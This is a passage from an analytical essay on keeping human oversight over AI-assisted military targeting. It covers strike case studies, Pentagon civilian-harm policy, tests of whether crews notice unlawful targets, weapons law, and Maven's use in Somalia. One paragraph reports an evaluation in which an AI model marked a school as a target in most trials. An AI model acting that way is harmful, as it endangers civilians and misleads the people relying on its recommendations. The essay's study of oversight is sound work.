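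Holds also delay lawful strikes. If each of the five wrongly places a hold on 1 per cent of lawful targets, about 49 of every 1,000 lawful strikes will be held at least once. At ten minutes per hold, resolving them all would take about eight hours. A ten-minute delay matters little when the target is a fixed building, but it can be too long for troops under fire. In an emergency, the commander should be able to lift a hold at once by stating a reason, which a second officer should review as soon as possible.

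There was time for a hold at Uruzgan. The attack took place about 12 kilometres from Khod, and the vehicles rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour, so they would have needed about 45 minutes to reach the troops even on a direct road. An analyst could have placed a hold with the reason "too far away to be flanking", and the commander would then have had to read this assessment, which in fact never reached him. He might still have attacked, because he had also received intercepted radio messages that suggested the Taliban were gathering.

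### The 2022 plan and the loss of its staff

In August 2022 the Pentagon published the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, which covered some of these safeguards. It set 11 objectives and 133 actions, with a deadline at the end of September 2025. It funded civilian-harm specialists in the military commands and a research and training hub, the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, and revived the training of red teams. One action required the Joint Staff to standardise how operations and intelligence staff express certainty. The Uruzgan inquiry had led to a similar order on standard terminology 12 years earlier.

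In May 2026, the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that the Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the deadline. The Inspector General also judged that the Joint Staff's work on terms for certainty might not achieve the plan's intent, a conclusion the Joint Staff disputed. Even before the cuts to the programme, more than a dozen Pentagon organisations struggled to hire qualified people, and the senior committee in charge did not establish who was responsible for each action until December 2024.

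The programme had still made progress by February 2025, when two senior officials separately proposed closing or shrinking the centre. The defence secretary had announced no decision by April 2026, but much of the programme had already stopped. The committee no longer met, and the Army had stopped funding red-team instructors and a database of civilian harm. An official at one command said it had shed most of its specialists by March 2025. The Los Angeles Times reported that cuts of roughly 90 per cent across several teams had left fewer than 20 people. Such cuts leave few specialists who could use a right to place a hold.

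The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon may be failing to comply with a policy that federal law requires. Just Security went further, publishing an analysis that presents the findings as evidence that the Pentagon is violating its own policy and federal law. The Intercept (2026) quoted a former head of harm assessments at the centre, who called the review a "whitewash" that played down the damage. It also quoted a July letter in which ten Democratic lawmakers wrote that the cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties. The Pentagon's policy chief replied to the inspector general that the centre still had full-time staff and therefore complied with the law. He rejected the need for a compliance plan, and both of the review's recommendations remain unresolved.

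The effect of the cuts on strikes is harder to establish. Military officials told the inspector general that losing these staff raises the risk of civilian deaths, but this is a professional judgement, not a measurement. In 2024 the Government Accountability Office recommended that the Pentagon set measures to evaluate the plan's effect, and the Pentagon disagreed. The inspector general finished gathering evidence in September 2025, five months before the strike on the school in Minab, so the review does not show whether a full team would have prevented that strike.

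### When no single person decides

People in Nevada, Florida, Kandahar and Khod all influenced the strike in Uruzgan. AI involves even more people, including the engineers who design the software and those who label its training data. Bode calls the result distributed agency, meaning that the ability to choose and act arises from the interaction between people and machines and does not belong to either alone. She builds partly on her earlier work with Nadibaidze on decision-support systems.

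A serious objection to relying on better displays is that an officer with shared notes, a countdown and a hold button still chooses from targets that software has ranked, in categories that someone else defined. Bode doubts that such problems have simple solutions. She also criticises the common military approach of giving people and machines the tasks that each does best, because it creates new weaknesses, such as lapses in vigilance.

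She is persuasive about how decisions form, but an interface may still restore some of what is lost. At Uruzgan, investigators could trace how the reports changed because they had the chat messages and recordings of the crew's conversations. Several of the failures had simple remedies, such as sending the analysts' own words to the commander. Because many people were involved, several of them also had a chance to stop the attack.

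The objection is stronger when applied to choices made long before a strike, such as the score at which software nominates a person as a target. An operator can put one name on hold, but only someone with authority over the whole system can correct the rest.

van Diggelen and colleagues agree that there is no single moral decision-maker. They cite research that divides the path from the political decision to go to war to the execution of an attack into 24 stages. Armed forces, they point out, have centuries of experience in assigning responsibility among many people. Their solution is to design the whole team so that people make every moral decision and machines only carry those decisions out.

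A guided torpedo meets this condition because a person chose its target before launch. An unmanned boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat may not, and van Diggelen and colleagues accept that the boundary is unclear. The condition is also hard to apply to decision-support software. Software that labels a vehicle "hostile" does not order an attack, but the label can largely determine what the commander does.

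### Meaningful human command

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, question whether control is the right aim. They argue that "meaningful human control" assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them. They prefer to build on mission command, in which a commander sets the purpose, acceptable risk and limits, and trusts subordinates to choose the method. They draw on Australian doctrine, which defines command in terms of responsibility, authority, decision-making, leadership and accountability, and uses control to refer to how subordinates carry out orders.

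This model suits situations where a commander cannot steer each drone, either because there are 100 of them or because the enemy has jammed the radio. Clear limits on area, time and type of target then offer more protection than a control that doesn't work. The model also keeps a named commander responsible even when many people and machines contribute to an attack.

Mission command depends on subordinates who understand the commander's purpose and notice when an order no longer serves it. A sergeant told to stop a convoy can see a child at the window and call back for new instructions. Software can do the same only if its designers anticipated the situation, and nobody can hold it responsible if it continues with the order. Hepworth and colleagues themselves answer "yes and no" to whether machines can meet several principles of mission command.

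The Uruzgan commander had authority and clear responsibility and was willing to wait for hours, but he still approved an attack on civilians because the reports that reached him were wrong. Command therefore needs the same honest reporting as control. It also needs a way to intervene wherever the technology allows one, even when the orders at launch were good. After launching a cruise missile with a working link, a commander may have most of an hour in which someone could notice a school and the attack could still be stopped.

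## Testing whether operators notice

Armed forces can find out before a war whether their crews would notice a school on a target list. To do so, they have to measure what operators know as they work and observe what crews do when some targets are unlawful.

### Measuring situational awareness

Mica Endsley, who defined the three levels of situational awareness, also devised the best-known way to measure it, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). A crew works in a simulator. At an unannounced moment the simulation freezes, the screens go blank and each person answers questions from memory. Testers compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

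In the invented case of the warehouse beside the clinic, testers could freeze the simulation at 01:52, two minutes after the bus of casualties arrives. They could ask how many vehicles are in the yard (perception), whether anything has changed the casualty estimate (comprehension) and how many people will be near the warehouse when the bomb hits at 02:00 (projection). They could also ask about the system, for example which mode the weapon is in. If most operators count the bus but leave the estimate at eight people, the estimate probably needs to appear next to the video.

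SAGAT needs a simulator because it freezes the task to question operators, which can't be done in a real operation. It also depends on memory, so an operator can lose marks for not remembering the date of the no-strike list despite knowing exactly where to find it. The questions also give hints. An operator who has been asked about buses is likely to start counting them, so testers should also ask about many things that don't matter.

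In the 1990s Frank Durso and colleagues developed an alternative for air traffic controllers, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM). The operator keeps working with the screens on. A signal shows that a question is waiting, and the operator accepts it when they have time. The delay before accepting indicates workload, and the time from question to answer indicates awareness. An operator who gives the date of the list in two seconds remembered it or knew where to look, while one who needs fifteen seconds had to search.

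SPAM's questions can give hints too, while the operator still has time to act on them. "Is anyone in the clinic's yard?" makes the operator look at the yard, and may save the patients in the simulation. Busy operators also put questions off until the scene is calm, so testers learn least about the most hectic moments. In a 2021 review, Endsley found that SAGAT detected differences between test conditions in 94 per cent of studies, compared with 64 per cent for SPAM. Endsley developed SAGAT, so she is not a neutral judge, but she also found that the two methods predicted performance about equally well.

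The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART), which the British researcher R. M. Taylor developed for aircrew, relies on self-ratings. After the task, operators rate ten aspects of it from 1 to 7, and testers add these up in three groups:

SART score = understanding − (demand on attention − supply of attention)

An operator who gives 18 for understanding, 12 for demand and 20 for supply has a SART score of 18 − (12 − 20) = 26, on a scale from −14 to 46. The ratings take a few minutes and don't interrupt the task, so a force can use them even after a real operation. But people don't know what they have missed, so an operator who never saw the bus has no reason to give a low mark for understanding. SART is more useful alongside SAGAT, because high self-ratings combined with wrong SAGAT answers reveal overconfidence.

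### Planting legal problems

People may know a fact and still not act on it. At Uruzgan, the analysts knew about the children and the attack went ahead. In a fuller test, evaluators give a trained crew a normal shift of targets, a few of which would be unlawful to attack, and record what happens. The crew should include everyone who takes part in a real decision, from the analyst to the commander, using their usual screens, software and radios.

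Each planted problem needs a lawful case that looks similar. Otherwise, a crew could score well by objecting to anything that resembles a school. The examples here are invented.

| Planted problem | Where the evidence is | Lawful twin |
|---|---|---|
| School that the database lists as a naval building | Separate entrances and play markings in the latest image | Naval barracks with a sports pitch |
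| Working clinic missing from the no-strike list | An aid agency's notification in another database | Former clinic that two sources confirm now holds only rockets |
| Bus that reaches the clinic after approval | Live video, ten minutes before impact | Bus that drives past without stopping |
| Fighter who surrenders | Raised hands, visible for eight seconds | Fighter who raises his arms to lift a crate |

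Lawyers who take no part in the test should independently classify every target in advance. If they disagree about a target, testers shouldn't score the crew's answer as right or wrong, but they can still check whether the crew noticed the fact that caused the disagreement.

The software should make the same kinds of mistake in the test as in service, so some planted problems should come with a confident recommendation and no warning. In November 2026 Vals, an American company that evaluates AI, showed commercial models satellite images of the school in Minab and asked them to mark targets. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of ordinary trials, according to 24tv.ua's *Це доступно кожному*, a Ukrainian news report. Military versions of such models may behave differently. No crew took part, so a force would still have to test how often crews accept a wrong target.

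Testers also have to decide what share of the targets should be unlawful. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search cluttered pictures for tools. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in 100 did. A test in which every third target is unlawful will therefore make crews look better than they are. But if only one target in 100 is unlawful, testers need 6,000 targets to include 60 unlawful ones. One in 20 is a tolerable compromise, provided the force treats the measured miss rate as a probable underestimate.

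The test should give crews as much time per target as the force's war plan does. If they will have five minutes in a war, they should have five minutes in the test, including in the tenth hour of a night shift. Some airports keep their staff alert by inserting pictures of fake weapons into the X-rays of real luggage. A targeting cell could do something similar with planted files, but it should confine them to a system that cannot send orders to aircraft, because a fictitious target could otherwise end up on a real strike list.

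### Scoring detection, time and the stop

Suppose crews review 1,200 targets, 60 of them unlawful. Someone notices the problem in 51 cases and tells a colleague in 45. The concern reaches the commander in 42, and the attack is stopped in time in 36. A supplier could advertise a detection rate of 85 per cent, even though 40 per cent of the unlawful attacks would still go ahead.

The failures at each step need different remedies. Nobody noticed nine of the problems, which suggests a fault in the display or in how crews divide their attention. In six cases someone noticed but kept quiet, which better screens won't fix. Three concerns were reported but never reached the commander. In the last six cases the commander either overruled the concern or received it too late, and testers should distinguish between the two.

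Testers have to ask people what they thought at the time to find the six who kept quiet. They can do this while replaying the recording with each person straight after the shift. Logs help to check the answers, for example by showing that an operator enlarged the image of the school. Testers should also record the reason for each objection, because a crew may hold the strike on a school due to bad weather without noticing the problem.

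Time to detection is measured from the moment the evidence becomes available. Averaging the times for detected problems alone makes a poor crew look fast, because such a crew finds only the obvious ones. A better measure is the share of all problems that crews noticed before each deadline, such as "40 per cent within one minute, 70 per cent within four".

If the crews also objected to 57 of the 1,140 lawful targets, their false objection rate is 5 per cent. A force should report this figure with the detection rate, since a crew that stopped every attack would catch every violation. To compare two displays, it should assign crews to them at random and give both groups the same targets.

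### What a clean result proves

Now suppose the crews stop all 60 unlawful attacks. Their true miss rate could still be well above zero, since a crew that misses one problem in 50 will often get through 60 without a miss. If the miss rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of no misses in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that remains compatible with a clean result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would make this chance 5 per cent:

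highest plausible miss rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

| Independent trials without a miss | Highest plausible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If one planned strike in 100 is unlawful and crews miss 5 per cent of those, they will miss one unlawful strike in every 2,000 planned. At 1,000 targets a day, roughly the first day's total in Iran, they would miss one every two days. A single miss in the 60 trials would raise the limit to nearly 8 per cent.

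The 60 trials may also cover several kinds of problem. If there are six kinds with ten trials each, operators who miss nothing in the test could still have a true miss rate of up to 26 per cent for one kind, such as surrendering fighters. A buyer should ask for the number of trials of each kind as well as the total.

Repeated trials by one crew are not independent. Suppose a crew's lawyer wrongly believes that a clinic loses its protection if it is missing from the no-strike list. That crew will repeatedly miss unlisted clinics that a crew with a better lawyer will catch. Three hundred trials with the second crew would reveal almost nothing about the first. Crews also learn during the test, so after one planted school they will look for more.

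Statisticians allow for this by reducing the number of trials they count:

effective trials = total trials ÷ (1 + (trials per crew − 1) × correlation)

The correlation runs from 0 to 1 and measures how alike one crew's results are. If it is 0.1, then 300 problems spread over five crews count as only about 43 independent ones, and even if the crews miss none, the true miss rate could still be nearly 7 per cent. The same 300 problems spread over 60 crews count as about 214, and that upper limit falls to 1.4 per cent. Testing more crews therefore lowers the limit far more than testing the same crews for longer. Testers have to estimate the correlation from earlier tests, because they can't tell from results without any misses whether misses would have clustered in particular crews.

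In full simulations with one problem in every 20 targets and 14 targets per shift, presenting 300 problems takes about 430 crew shifts. To reduce that number, a force could test operators on fixed buildings with recorded files and save full simulations for problems that appear after approval.

### What the law and national rules require

Article 36 of the 1977 Protocol requires states to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law in some or all circumstances. It doesn't mention interfaces, but a reviewer who learns that trained crews regularly mistake ambulances for launchers on a weapon's display has good reason to restrict the weapon's use. Lawyers disagree about whether software that only recommends targets counts as a means or method of warfare, so a state could buy such software without reviewing it under this article.

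The United States is not bound by Article 36 but reviews weapons under its own rules. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The interface must be readily understandable to trained operators, show the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. The directive also requires realistic testing and training that covers the system's capabilities and limits. But it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so it probably doesn't cover a separate program such as Maven, which nominates targets that people then strike by other means.

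Britain's rules on military AI, JSP 936, apply across defence, including to decision-support software. The Ministry of Defence published them in November 2024 to put its ethical principles for AI into practice. One principle requires the relevant people to have an appropriate understanding of a system and its outputs, and designers must build in the means for them to gain it.

None of these texts sets a pass mark. A supplier could show that operators understand every control and still not know how often they would notice that a strike would hit a school. A force that wants to know has to write detection rates, and the number of crews to be tested, into its own contracts.

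### The UN expert group's text

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states, restricts weapons that are indiscriminate or cause excessive injury. On the night of 4–5 September 2026, its expert group on autonomous weapons adopted a set of elements for a possible new instrument. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* notes that the text is not binding.

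The group's chair, Robert in den Bosch, presented the report a week later. He spoke of a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of these weapons "in different circumstances can be understood", according to the machine-made transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. This requirement underpins the measures for reducing risk throughout a weapon's life.

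The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an earlier draft dated 18 December, was more specific. It called on states to ensure that a weapon's capabilities, limits and anticipated effects *are* understood, through realistic simulations and training for operators and their chain of command. It also called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" and measures against automation bias. In its *Statement on Box V* (2026), Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty, welcomed the clause on interfaces and training as a contribution to users' "functional understanding".

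The chair's summary doesn't mention interfaces or operators, so the draft is better evidence of what states discussed than of what they adopted. If his phrase reflects the final wording, the change from "are understood" to "can be understood" matters, because a tester could have checked whether a weapon's effects are understood. The effects "can be understood" if an engineer with a manual can explain them, even if the sergeant on duty doesn't understand them.

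In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch welcomes the text's affirmation that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement. It also reports that references to predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability and ethical considerations were removed after objections from states including Russia and the United States. Traceability would have been the most useful of these to investigators, who have to work out which information led to a strike.

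Some states are already limiting what remains. According to another United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which is not a party to the 1977 Protocol, said just before the adoption that the references to human judgement create no new legal standard and that each state will conduct legal reviews in line with its own obligations.

The text is also limited to systems that can identify, select and engage targets themselves, so it would not apply to target identification software such as Maven. However, the chair explained in the same session that coverage depends only on what a system is capable of doing, not on its purpose or primary function. On that reading, the text could cover software that a force connects to fire control, even if its makers sold it as decision support.

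In November the convention's review conference gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, and decisions need consensus. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that the work will run until 2028, with no guarantee of a treaty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that the conference missed the opportunity to start negotiating one. States that want to restore the draft's clauses on interfaces and training have until 2028 to argue for them.

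### Civilian harm after Maven reached Somalia

No simulation reproduces a war exactly, so evidence from real strikes matters too. In December 2017, American forces began using Project Maven's image recognition at a base in Somalia. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compares strikes in the two years before with those in the two years after. The counts come from Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a news summary of the version in The Intercept, and the deaths per strike are calculated from them.

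| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Minimum deaths rose to 3.2 times their earlier level, mostly because there were 2.4 times as many strikes. Deaths per strike rose by about a third. Maven was meant, among other things, to find more targets faster, so it may have contributed to the increase in strikes without making any single strike more dangerous.

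The change in how often strikes harmed civilians is weaker evidence than it looks. The fractions correspond to roughly 9 of 64 strikes and 31 of 153. If the underlying risk had stayed the same, chance alone would produce a gap at least this big about a quarter of the time.

American policy also changed in 2017. *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump* (Oladipo, 2026) describes how the Pentagon lowered the threshold for drone strikes, let less senior commanders approve them and reduced the certainty it required about civilian casualties. Together, these changes could raise every figure in the table without any AI. In The Continent's *A US drone killed a Somali mother and her daughter*, a man who had worked on strikes in Afghanistan and Africa says crews in Afghanistan normally had to meet five conditions before a strike, and that the requirements in Africa were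 looser. Shabibi cites the policy changes and greater use of private contractors, and accepts that other factors contributed.

The counts are uncertain. Airwars builds them from military statements, news reports, social media and internal military documents that journalists obtained through freedom-of-information requests (The Intercept, 2020). New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several forces bomb Somalia, so broad criteria risk blaming the United States for another force's strike. The two minimums in the table add up to 104 deaths in four years, but Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives a minimum of only 91 for the whole campaign since 2007, counting incidents that it rates as fairly reported or that American forces have confirmed. The comparison therefore probably includes weaker reports. American forces have confirmed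 only five deaths.

Shabibi correctly concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but these data couldn't have shown a benefit even if there had been one. If the looser rules alone would have raised the share of harmful strikes to 1 in 4, and Maven brought it down to 1 in 5, the table would look the same as it does now.

A fairer comparison would be between strikes that used Maven and strikes that did not, under the same rules and in the same months, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used it. In the part of its reply to the article that Bot Mutiny quotes, Palantir said Maven is "critical" to protecting civilians in war but did not address the figures. The article contains no reply from the Pentagon. Later years will be even harder to study because US Africa Command has stopped including casualty assessments in its statements on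 strikes, according to Long War Journal's *US refocuses air campaign in Somalia on Shabaab* (2026).

We can learn more about operators from one case in the article than from the totals. During the 2019 raid in Syria on Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. A survivor, Barakat, says he and his two friends, who both died, were farm workers on their way home. The American military rejected his claim. If he is right, the software detected the vehicle correctly and people misinterpreted the detection. Investigators would need to know what the screen showed alongside the detection, and whether anything on it suggested a threat.

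### Records of what the operator saw

Armed forces don't always record whether AI played a part in a strike. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) reports that a senior official later said publicly that AI had helped identify targets for that series of strikes. US Central Command first said there was no indication that AI was used in this one. It then told Airwars that it had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was among the 85 that the official meant. Airwars has also reviewed hundreds of American assessments of civilian harm and found none that examined the technology used to choose the target.

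A single field in the strike log recording which software nominated or classified the target would have been enough to answer the question, but reconstructing what an operator saw requires more information.

| Record | What it would settle | Where investigators needed it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording of each screen, or a log that can redraw it | Whether a fact was visible, and for how long | USS *Vincennes*: the tapes fixed the altitude but not which number a sailor had read out |
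| Databases and no-strike list as they stood that day | Whether the system held the right fact | Minab: an analyst's remarks were in a separate tool |
| Software version, score, threshold and recommendation | What the software proposed, and how firmly | Iraq, February 2024 |
| Warnings that appeared, and checks that didn't run | Whether silence meant "clear" | Minab: some staff expected the software to flag old data |
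| Messages and voice in their original words | What each person knew | Uruzgan: the drone crew reworded reports |
| Mode, radio links and last moment to cancel | Whether anyone could still have stopped the attack | Patriot: launchers fired once an officer made them ready |

All these records should be timestamped from the same clock, since a discrepancy of a few seconds can make it unclear whether a warning came before or after a launch. Limited storage is a weak reason not to keep them. A screen recording at two megabits per second takes up about 7 gigabytes in an eight-hour shift, so 20 workstations running around the clock would produce about 430 gigabytes a day, which fits on an ordinary laptop drive.

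Secrecy is a stronger objection, because the recordings would show an enemy what American or British sensors can and can't see. A force can classify the recordings and still give investigators access, but the unit that carried out the strike shouldn't be able to delete them. Operators may also fear that every glance will be held against them. Limiting access to safety reviews and investigations of possible violations would ease some of that fear.

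A recording shows what was on the screen, but not whether the operator noticed it. Eye-tracking doesn't settle this either, because people can look straight at something without noticing it, as radiologists did with a gorilla inserted into lung scans. But investigators can replay the recording, with the place names changed, to crews who don't know how the strike ended. If 18 of 20 crews stop the attack, it is hard to argue that the original crew did what a reasonably well-informed person would have done. If only two stop it, the display and procedures need changing more than the crew does.
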